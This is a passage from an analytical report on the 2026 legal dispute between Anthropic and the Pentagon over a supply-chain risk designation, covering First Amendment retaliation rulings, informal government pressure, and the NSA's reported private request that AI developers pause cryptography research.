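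Amodei had written to Michael with deference for three months, but his memo to employees had a completely different tone. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologized for the memo's tone on March 5, saying that he had written it within hours of a chaotic set of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views." The Pentagon announced the formal designation the same day.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that the talks had resumed, and Amodei spoke of "productive conversations." Soon afterward, on March 6, Michael wrote on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic, according to AIChief. Two days earlier, he had told Amodei that they were nearly done.

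Each side had given the other a reason to stop negotiating. A person familiar with Anthropic told the BBC that the talks failed partly because the president and other officials had publicly berated the company (*Anthropic labelled a supply chain risk by Pentagon*). That is one side's explanation, and the leaked memo probably didn't help either. But the memo can't explain the designation, because Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, before anyone outside Anthropic is known to have read the memo. The Pentagon's lawyers relied on the memo only later.

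Anthropic sued on March 9. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

### Cooperation over Mythos

Other parts of the government were soon working with Anthropic again. On April 7, the company announced Project Glasswing, which used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in important software, and it later gave government partners access to the model. On April 17, seven weeks after the president wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive."

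Around the same time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently using an Anthropic model while the department's head defended the company's exclusion in court. The government gave the district court no evidence explaining why it would work this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

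The agencies may have cooperated because they wanted Mythos badly enough to accept the risk. They also didn't need to settle the earlier dispute first, because repairing software involved neither of the two forbidden uses. The cooperation didn't preserve Anthropic's older business with the military. By early October, BBC News was reporting that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's products.

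### Would silence have produced a deal?

The government told the district court that if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything in public, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk." On that view, the refusal alone made Anthropic a threat, and speaking publicly did not worsen its position.

The record gives this claim little support. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work and praised Claude. The government's lawyers pointed to one email in which Michael had mentioned trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. They also cited an incident in 2025 in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing showed that the agency had suspected bad intent or disliked the way Anthropic fixed the problem. No document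 mentions a supply-chain risk until after newspapers had reported on the negotiation. The government assembled this record and had a strong reason to include earlier signs of distrust, so their absence is strong evidence against the claim.

The government's explanation in court also doesn't fit its ultimatum. Its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract said. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by signing, and a signature would not have stopped a company that intended to sabotage its models in secret.

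None of this proves that silence would have protected Anthropic. Once the company had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless. Its failure to prove that does not establish the opposite. Some distrust may also have gone unrecorded. By Albergotti's account, Michael was already angry in December, before the coverage began. Anger about an answer falls well short of fear of sabotage, but it suggests that relations were worse than the emails indicate.

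The dates are awkward for Anthropic as well. Hegseth threatened the designation in a closed meeting on Tuesday, two days before Amodei's statement, so the statement can't have given him the idea. He linked the threat to the contract clause, and he also threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from companies that work with the Pentagon. He had therefore already threatened most of what he and the president announced on Friday. If Hegseth meant what he said, a silent refusal would have met the same penalty, though perhaps with fewer insults. The court reasoned that the press had been covering the dispute for weeks before the meeting, so the essay, the interview and the anonymous briefings remain possible causes. Anthropic could have withheld the essay and the interview, but it controlled only the briefings that its own people gave.

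Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) attributes Hegseth's action to both the company's public statements and its "positions in contract negotiations." The appeals court in Washington emphasized the negotiations. Its April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, defends the government on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the danger lay in a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses, and that a company remains free to criticize the government. The main obstacle to that defense is Michael's memorandum, which lists the company's criticism as a reason for the designation.

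A private deal on Anthropic's terms seems to have been unlikely in January. Hegseth had just required the clause in every AI contract, and Michael was rejecting the guardrails in emails he had no reason to expect the public to read. A deal on the Pentagon's terms was available throughout, but publicity made it harder for Amodei to take. According to The Decoder, a person briefed on the matter told Reuters that Amodei could not give in after his statement without alienating employees and customers who admired his stand.

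Silence might more plausibly have led to a quiet separation. When Michael offered "one more chance" in January, the alternative was apparently for the two sides to part ways. Amodei had offered to help with the transition, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. If Anthropic had stayed out of the news, it might have lost its contract but kept its other customers. But this also depended on officials staying quiet, which they had not done since January. Silence also could not have removed other possible motives. Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic, though they don't show that it influenced him.

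The draft of March 4 is the best evidence that publicity did not rule out a deal. Before Amodei's statement, Anthropic saw almost no change in the Pentagon's language. Six days after it, following the worst public week of the dispute, Michael had restored most of Anthropic's wording on bulk data and wanted one phrase changed. Public criticism and the war with Iran may each have pushed him toward that concession. The war began the day after Hegseth's announcement and made it harder for the Pentagon to give up Claude. But Michael may have been negotiating a deal his superiors no longer wanted. Hegseth had called his decision final five days before the draft, and it is unclear whether he would have approved it.

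## What the courts say about retaliation and informal pressure

Anthropic never learned whether Hegseth would have approved the March 4 draft. On March 9, it asked two courts to decide whether the government had punished it for speaking. Officials violate the First Amendment when they punish someone for protected speech, which lawyers call retaliation. But the government may choose its suppliers and has no duty to buy from its critics. Judges therefore have to distinguish punishment from a purchasing decision, and a developer considering going to the press needs to know roughly how they do it.

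### The test for retaliation

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the ordinary test for retaliation. Under that test, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have. An agency can nearly always name a lawful reason for dropping a supplier, so much of the case depends on whether it acted for that reason.

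Public employees and contractors get weaker protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court sided with a teacher whose school board had fired him over a letter to a newspaper about its spending. But it told judges to weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running public services efficiently. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) applied the same test to independent contractors. Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and criticized its commissioners, who then ended his contract.

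| | Ordinary retaliation test | *Pickering* and *Umbehr* balancing |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Officials use the government's power over the public at large | Officials manage their own staff or contracts |
| What the speaker must show | Protected speech, a response that would deter an ordinary person, and speech as a substantial motive | Speech on a matter of public concern, an adverse action, and speech as a substantial or motivating factor |
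| How the government can still win | By proving it would have acted the same way anyway | By proving that, or by showing that its legitimate administrative interests outweigh the speech |

*Umbehr* concerned an existing contract, and the Supreme Court expressly left open whether first-time bidders can sue. A developer with no government business would therefore be in a less certain legal position than Anthropic was if officials turned it away because of something it said.

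### Judge Lin's rulings in California

On March 26, 2026, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It suspended the president's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under section 3252. In the ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington had ruled.

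Judge Lin's final ruling, on August 27, was a summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. She rejected the government's argument that the case involved only a disagreement over contract terms and no speech. She wrote that contract talks with a government can raise questions of great public importance, citing a Supreme Court case about public-sector unions, and that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on government use of advanced AI in general. She also counted what Anthropic told the Pentagon privately as protected speech. By that reasoning, a developer that objects only in private can still have a retaliation claim.

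The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the dispute, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. In a brief to the court, 38 people working in AI wrote that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

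The parties did dispute the government's motive. Judge Lin relied on the timing, on officials' own words, and on the announcement of the punishment on social media before the Pentagon had made the required findings. The president and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took this to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Her interpretation is open to question, since Hegseth also accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations, a complaint about the contract. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence because it lists Anthropic's conduct "through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

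Judge Lin found that the government had not proved it would have acted the same way after a silent refusal. The government also argued that officials angry about speech would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement. She concluded the opposite, writing that the record plausibly showed officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

Judge Lin concluded that *Pickering* balancing did not apply because the bans that the president and Hegseth announced went far beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions other than keeping or ending a contract. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under the balancing test, since nothing showed that national security required such broad measures. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president,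 its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Her ruling leaves officials a much safer way to exclude a critic. She distinguished the case from one that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, decided earlier in 2026, in which unions challenged an executive order as retaliation. That order contained no retaliatory language, and the hostile remarks appeared in talking points issued with it. The Ninth Circuit found that the government would have issued the order anyway. If the Pentagon had simply let Anthropic's contract lapse, with a neutral letter, it would have been in a similar position and would also have had the benefit of *Pickering*.

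Anthropic's due process claim also depended on publicity. A company is generally entitled to notice and a chance to respond if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal work. In the classic case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials posted the names of people they considered excessive drinkers and banned liquor sales to them. Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon owed Anthropic notice before excluding it. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. An earlier exchange might have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could alter a deployed model.

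*Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) treats the August decision as a warning to officials about flimsy security allegations and hostile posts. Officials could also conclude from the decision that they should avoid public posts when they exclude another company.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The challenge to the other designation, under section 4713, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

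MeriTalk reported that the judges also said Anthropic had not shown that the designation chilled its speech during the litigation. This requirement is hard for a company to meet if it keeps speaking, because its continued speech suggests that it was not chilled. Judge Lin's test avoids this problem because it depends on how an ordinary speaker would react. But the April order concerned only temporary relief, which normally requires a company to show that it will suffer harm before the case ends.

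The judges disagreed at the argument on May 19. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas asked Anthropic's side to set aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, and suggested that the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation a "spectacular overreach."

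The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. She described an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations and a real prospect that Anthropic would add new limits. Michael had used nearly the same words in March, but about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The change helps the government's case, because a judge is more likely to see hostility as a business problem when it occurs in negotiations than when it occurs in the press.

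On September 25 the panel upheld the designation 2–1. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote for the majority, Rao joined him and Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the statute. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models created such a risk. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

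The majority rejected the speech claim because it attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather than to the company's speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On that view, there was no retaliation, however angrily officials wrote about the company.

The two rulings can operate together. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The California court ruled against the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

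### Why the two courts disagreed

The two courts reached different results partly because they reviewed different actions under different laws. Judge Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which even the government's lawyers struggled to connect to a security risk. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a designation limited to government purchasing. The Pentagon also had less to prove there because Section 4713 doesn't require the risk to come from an adversary.

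The courts also disagreed about how to treat a refusal that a company explains. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026) describes Anthropic as claiming it was punished for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its views. The D.C. Circuit focused on Anthropic's refusal to change its position, which it treated as a commercial decision with consequences for the buyer. Judge Lin focused on Anthropic's public statements and thought the First Amendment still applied even though they accompanied a negotiating position.

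If every refusal became protected speech once the company gave a moral reason for it, the government could hardly drop a supplier that objected on moral grounds. Judge Lin avoided this problem by leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and objecting only to the government's other punitive measures. The D.C. Circuit's approach has a different problem, because Michael blamed the company's public statements as well as its refusal in his own memorandum.

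The emphasis on unpredictability doesn't solve this problem. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than its rivals in this respect, so if opacity alone justified exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any developer it used. Only distrust set Anthropic apart, so it matters whether the distrust came from Anthropic's refusal or its criticism.

The courts may have differed most over how much to defer to the government on national security. Courts generally accept officials' security judgments because judges know less about military risk. Just Security argues that this deference should depend on expertise. On this view, judges should defer if the Pentagon decides that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not if it uses a security power to punish advocacy. Even Thayer, who defends the designation, agrees with Judge Lin that the government cannot end judicial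 review by invoking "national security."

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

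Granting the petition would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment. If the judgment stands, the Pentagon has a reason to use section 4713 against the next developer it distrusts, because only the D.C. Circuit hears those cases.

### Pressure without an order

Informal pressure is a request or threat that officials make without a legal order. Officials may argue, criticize and persuade, but they violate the First Amendment if they use the threat of government power to suppress speech, even without issuing an order. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers visited distributors to ask how they had responded. The commission could not ban a book, but distributors had good reason to take its notices as threats, and the Court ruled against the commission.

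*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo supervised insurers in New York. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in a private meeting that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of such business. A unanimous Supreme Court held that the NRA could sue because her alleged conduct, if true, coerced companies to punish the NRA's advocacy.

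The Supreme Court looked at Vullo's words and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. It also said that people are less likely to feel free to ignore an official with direct authority over them. This reasoning helps a developer that depends on the agency making the request. The Court rejected the argument that Vullo had targeted only business practices. Judge Lin relied on that point when the Pentagon said its dispute with Anthropic involved no speech.

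*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard informal pressure can be to prove. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed companies such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Although the plaintiffs had obtained thousands of pages of evidence, including officials' emails, the Supreme Court held six to three that they lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown an injury that the lawsuit could fix. The companies had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before some of the contacts. The plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that officials would probably cause more removals.

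The court never decided whether the officials' conduct amounted to coercion. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the pressure was subtler than in *Vullo* but no less coercive. He warned that a sophisticated enough campaign might now escape review.

### Why a quiet request is hard to challenge

Suppose an official phones a developer and asks it not to publish a finding. The developer is in a better legal position than the users in *Murthy*, because it knows who called, what they asked for and why it agreed. It would have standing if it refused and officials then punished it. But if it complies, its motives may be mixed, as the social media companies' were. It may also have worried about misuse or its own reputation, so a judge might find it hard to tell whether the call changed anything.

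Researchers and customers who lose access to the finding are in the same position as the *Murthy* plaintiffs but have even less evidence, because they may not know that the call took place. In *Murthy*, the companies that received the requests did not sue, and a developer that wants more government contracts may not sue either.

When officials apply pressure informally, such as by phone, there is often no formal decision for a court to cancel. Judge Lin could review Hegseth's announcement under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, because she found that it was a final action. A request with no legal effect usually isn't one. The developer could still sue under the First Amendment, but it would generally have to show a continuing threat to get an injunction. It would also be unlikely to collect damages, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme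 Court refused to let people sue federal officials personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. Vullo was a state official, so the NRA could seek damages from her, but in 2025 an appeals court found her immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Some government requests may not involve the First Amendment. Asking a company to withhold a research paper clearly concerns speech, but asking it to drop a contract term or delay a model's release may not. The law on whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled.

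### Speaking out and staying silent

A developer that speaks publicly creates evidence, because the dates of its statements are easy to prove and officials who reply in anger may reveal their motives, as the president and Hegseth did. Speaking publicly can also attract support. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while the docket lists a single outside brief for the Pentagon. Anthropic still did not win there. A developer also has to stay in business until a judge acts, which took four weeks in California and might be too long for a smaller company.

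The protection is also limited. Judge Lin's ruling in California protected Anthropic from a sweeping punishment but did not guarantee it another military contract. A developer that argues with the government in public should expect to lose the business in dispute. For now, the statute the government uses determines whether the developer can also lose the right to work on other companies' Pentagon contracts.

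A developer that refuses privately has a weaker claim than one that refuses in public, though Judge Lin's ruling gives it some protection. The agency can cite the refusal as the reason for whatever it does next, and without press coverage or angry posts, the developer may have no way to show another motive. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the refusal alone is probably a sufficient reason. The developer can improve its chances by putting its objections and reasons in writing and asking officials to do the same. A witness can also help, as Sarah Heck's sworn account of the closed February 24 meeting helped Anthropic.

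A developer that gives in to informal pressure has the least protection. It has avoided the punishment that would have supported a retaliation claim. To claim coercion, it would have to tell a court about an arrangement it agreed to keep quiet and accuse the agency it was trying to please.

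## The National Security Agency's private requests on code-breaking research

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop some of their code-breaking research. None of them sued or complained to the press, and the request became public only in December, months after the private talks began. This is the main recent case of a dispute handled privately, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources.

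### What the developers found

Two computers on the internet often have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. They can do so safely because some calculations are easy to perform and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers, and anyone who could work back from the product to the primes could break it. Mathematicians have never proved that this is hard, but they trust RSA because decades of attempts to break it have failed.

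A mathematical shortcut for breaking a cryptographic method affects every product that uses the method, while an ordinary software flaw affects one product and its maker can patch it. If the shortcut is good enough, the only remedy is to replace the method. Governments and companies had already begun replacing RSA and similar methods because a large quantum computer could break them. Since 2024, NIST has published "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

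In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the mathematics, had "always existed," and did not affect the post-quantum standards. This suggests that the flaws are in older encryption methods, but neither the companies nor the government has named one. The companies also wrote that the public faced no immediate threat. VandeHei, however, reports that the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts may be accurate, since an attack that only a few companies could afford is not an immediate threat to most people.

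Anthropic had published a different finding on November 30, about a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Sabin reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) that by December 2 a newly formed group of independent cryptographers had concluded that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Outside experts could not check the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld.

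### From private warnings to public statements

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Developers tell the NSA and CAISI about faster progress than expected | The companies confirm that they reported findings; the date comes from an article with no named source |
| October | Anthropic's cryptography research goes on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
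| December 2 | The NSA warns the public | The NSA's press release |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports the request to pause | Unnamed sources |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge their findings | The joint statement |
| December 6 | Axios reports that the administration has turned back several models | An article with no named source |
| December 7 | Reuters reports proposed rules for cryptography research | Two unnamed sources |
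| December 8 | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause | News coverage of the NSA's reply |

At the start of October, the NSA announced new post-quantum measures for national security systems and presented them as protection against quantum computers. If the developers' warnings had reached the agency by then, it had a second reason to hurry, which the announcement did not mention.

The request to pause apparently came in the same period. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's account that the NSA also asked the two companies to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. It made these requests weeks before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA.

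On December 2, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. The agency told organizations to list everything that depends on the older methods, to require the new ones when buying equipment, and to make sure their systems could switch again if necessary. It did not name a company or an algorithm, or mention a pause.

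The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the move to the new standards. A mathematician who works on cryptography called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

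On December 2, a deep secret became a shallow one, in Pozen's terms. The public now knew that somebody had found weaknesses, but not which methods were weak or how weak. The request to pause stayed hidden for one more day.

### How good is the evidence for the pause?

Nobody has published the request. The New York Times, Axios and Reuters each reported it without naming a source, and they may share some sources. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every developer had paused, but the Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that all three had at the NSA's request.

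Two public statements make the reports more believable. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government "correctly has decided" that it gets to settle how such work proceeds and "who sees what when." He was describing a decision that officials had already made, though he did not confirm a pause. The day before, in the joint statement, his company and Anthropic had defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities and cited an argument against slowing legitimate research. They would have had little reason to cite it if nobody had suggested slowing that research.

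The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions. On December 8 it denied that it was slowing AI, as Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). An agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it was not slowing AI as a whole, so the denial and the reports may conflict less than they seem to. The NSA very likely asked for some kind of pause, but the scope of the request and how firmly officials made it are less certain.

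The case for the proposed rules is weaker. According to the two people who spoke to Reuters, the NSA has shown the companies a plan under which people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see significant findings first, and developers would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not find out whether the government intends these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

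VandeHei's claim that the administration has rejected several unreleased models has the least support. He gives no source or date, names no model or developer, and doesn't explain what a rejection involves. Because the June executive order is voluntary, an official who "rejects" a model may only be advising a company to wait. Part of the claim could refer to the Commerce Department's June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was public. VandeHei has no obvious motive to embarrass the administration, since he ends by praising its handling of encryption as "smart, proactive thinking." Still, one article is weak evidence for what he likens to a secret regulatory regime.

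### What secrecy gained

The clearest benefit of keeping the findings private is that attackers did not receive instructions. Once a company publishes a mathematical method, anyone with enough computing power can use it, and the company can't take it back. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted internal access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Withholding the code-breaking method also protects people whom an encryption upgrade cannot help. If a foreign intelligence service copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2025, new encryption adopted in 2027 would not protect those copies. They stay unreadable only until someone who holds them learns how to break the old encryption. The NSA's warning about stolen data is therefore a good argument for keeping the details of the method secret.

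Pausing the research goes further than keeping quiet about its results, because it also limits how many code-breaking shortcuts a company has that could be stolen. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. He notes that the developers are responsible for their own security, so the government had to rely on them to prevent theft.

It is harder to show that the months of secrecy gave defenders time to prepare. The NSA had guidance ready when it issued its warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. But the time gained before December was mostly useful to the few people who already knew, because nobody had warned banks, hospitals or equipment makers. Reuters reported that Google and the software organization Mozilla sped up their moves after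 the December announcement.

### What secrecy cost

The delay may have cost some buyers money. The NSA warned that certain protections are built into a device's hardware, where they can be difficult or impossible to update, so equipment bought with the old methods may need costly replacement. An organization that ordered such equipment in October did so without knowing what the agency and the developers knew. The cost is smaller than it looks, because NIST and the NSA had been recommending the new standards for years on account of quantum computers, and buyers who followed that advice lost nothing.

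Uncertainty spread after the government disclosed part of the story. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December 2 announcement. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They could say little more because they did not know what the developers had found. A full explanation might also have alarmed investors, but it would have let independent cryptographers tell them how serious the problem was, as they had with Anthropic's published attack.

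In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) blames the confusion largely on who was allowed to speak. NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, posted one short statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which much of the cryptography community distrusts. By his account, the outside experts who knew more had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. Even without a gag order, an expert who wants to keep learning about the findings has to keep quiet about them, including when the public explanation is poor.

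Nobody has identified a legal basis for the pause, such as a statute or an order, and because the developers apparently complied, no court has had reason to examine it. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, and the government has rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters reported that doing so now would impose the strictest limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

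An outside check matters more here than with most agencies because the NSA's two jobs conflict. Protecting American communications requires replacing weak methods quickly, but a weakness that nobody else knows about helps the agency read foreign communications. There is no evidence that the NSA delayed its warning to exploit the findings, and VandeHei reports that it moved fast. But only the agency could judge whether it had waited too long. Congress's intelligence committees could provide a check, but VandeHei's account of the private conversations mentions only the administration and the developers.

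One of the people who spoke to Reuters said Anthropic lost nearly two months. The other said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' findings and then forbid them to read their own work. Because American developers employ foreign experts around the world, they would have to seek exemptions under the proposed rules or restrict key research to Americans.

### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

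Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* in Fortune on December 4. She argued that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but keep working, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

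Goldwasser's position separates publishing a code-breaking method from continuing to look for one. The developers had already agreed to withhold their methods, so the open question is whether they should keep searching. They have good reason to, because cryptographers trust a system only after many skilled people have tried to break it. If developers stop using the strongest American models for this work, defenders will not learn which systems most urgently need replacing.

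The case for a pause depends on how an adversary is most likely to get the method. Each new American discovery adds to the danger if the adversary would have to steal the method, but a pause would not slow an adversary that could find it independently. Soghoian expects independent discovery and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. A model's general ability is only a rough guide to progress on one set of problems, and Chinese researchers might not know where to look. But a 90-day lead would disappear long before most organizations had replaced their encryption. Even Google, which had set an ambitious schedule in March, was aiming for 2029.

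A pause of a few months would therefore end with most of the vulnerable systems still in use, while one that lasted until they were gone would give foreign laboratories years to catch up. Goldwasser's argument is strong against both kinds of pause but weaker against stricter security for the people and computers doing the research. The NSA's reported request did not reject her view entirely, since it left room for a small team to continue. Who would supervise that team is a harder question, because the agency wants to coordinate the work and could also use the team's findings.

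### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In July 1977, NSA employee Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms export rules. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Researchers still presented their work at the conference that autumn.

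The following April, the government used its formal powers under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act lets it order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for a voice scrambler that he and his partners hoped to sell to ordinary radio users. Each faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed his invention.

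Both men fought the orders publicly. Werner Baum, the chancellor of Davida's university, protested on his behalf, and newspapers and scientific journals covered the dispute. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's later in 1978. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, conceded that the order on Davida had been a mistake.

Inman kept trying to limit publication. He made his case in public, which was unusual for a director of the agency, and asked universities to discuss the problem with him. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university leaders, the NSA's general counsel and Davida.

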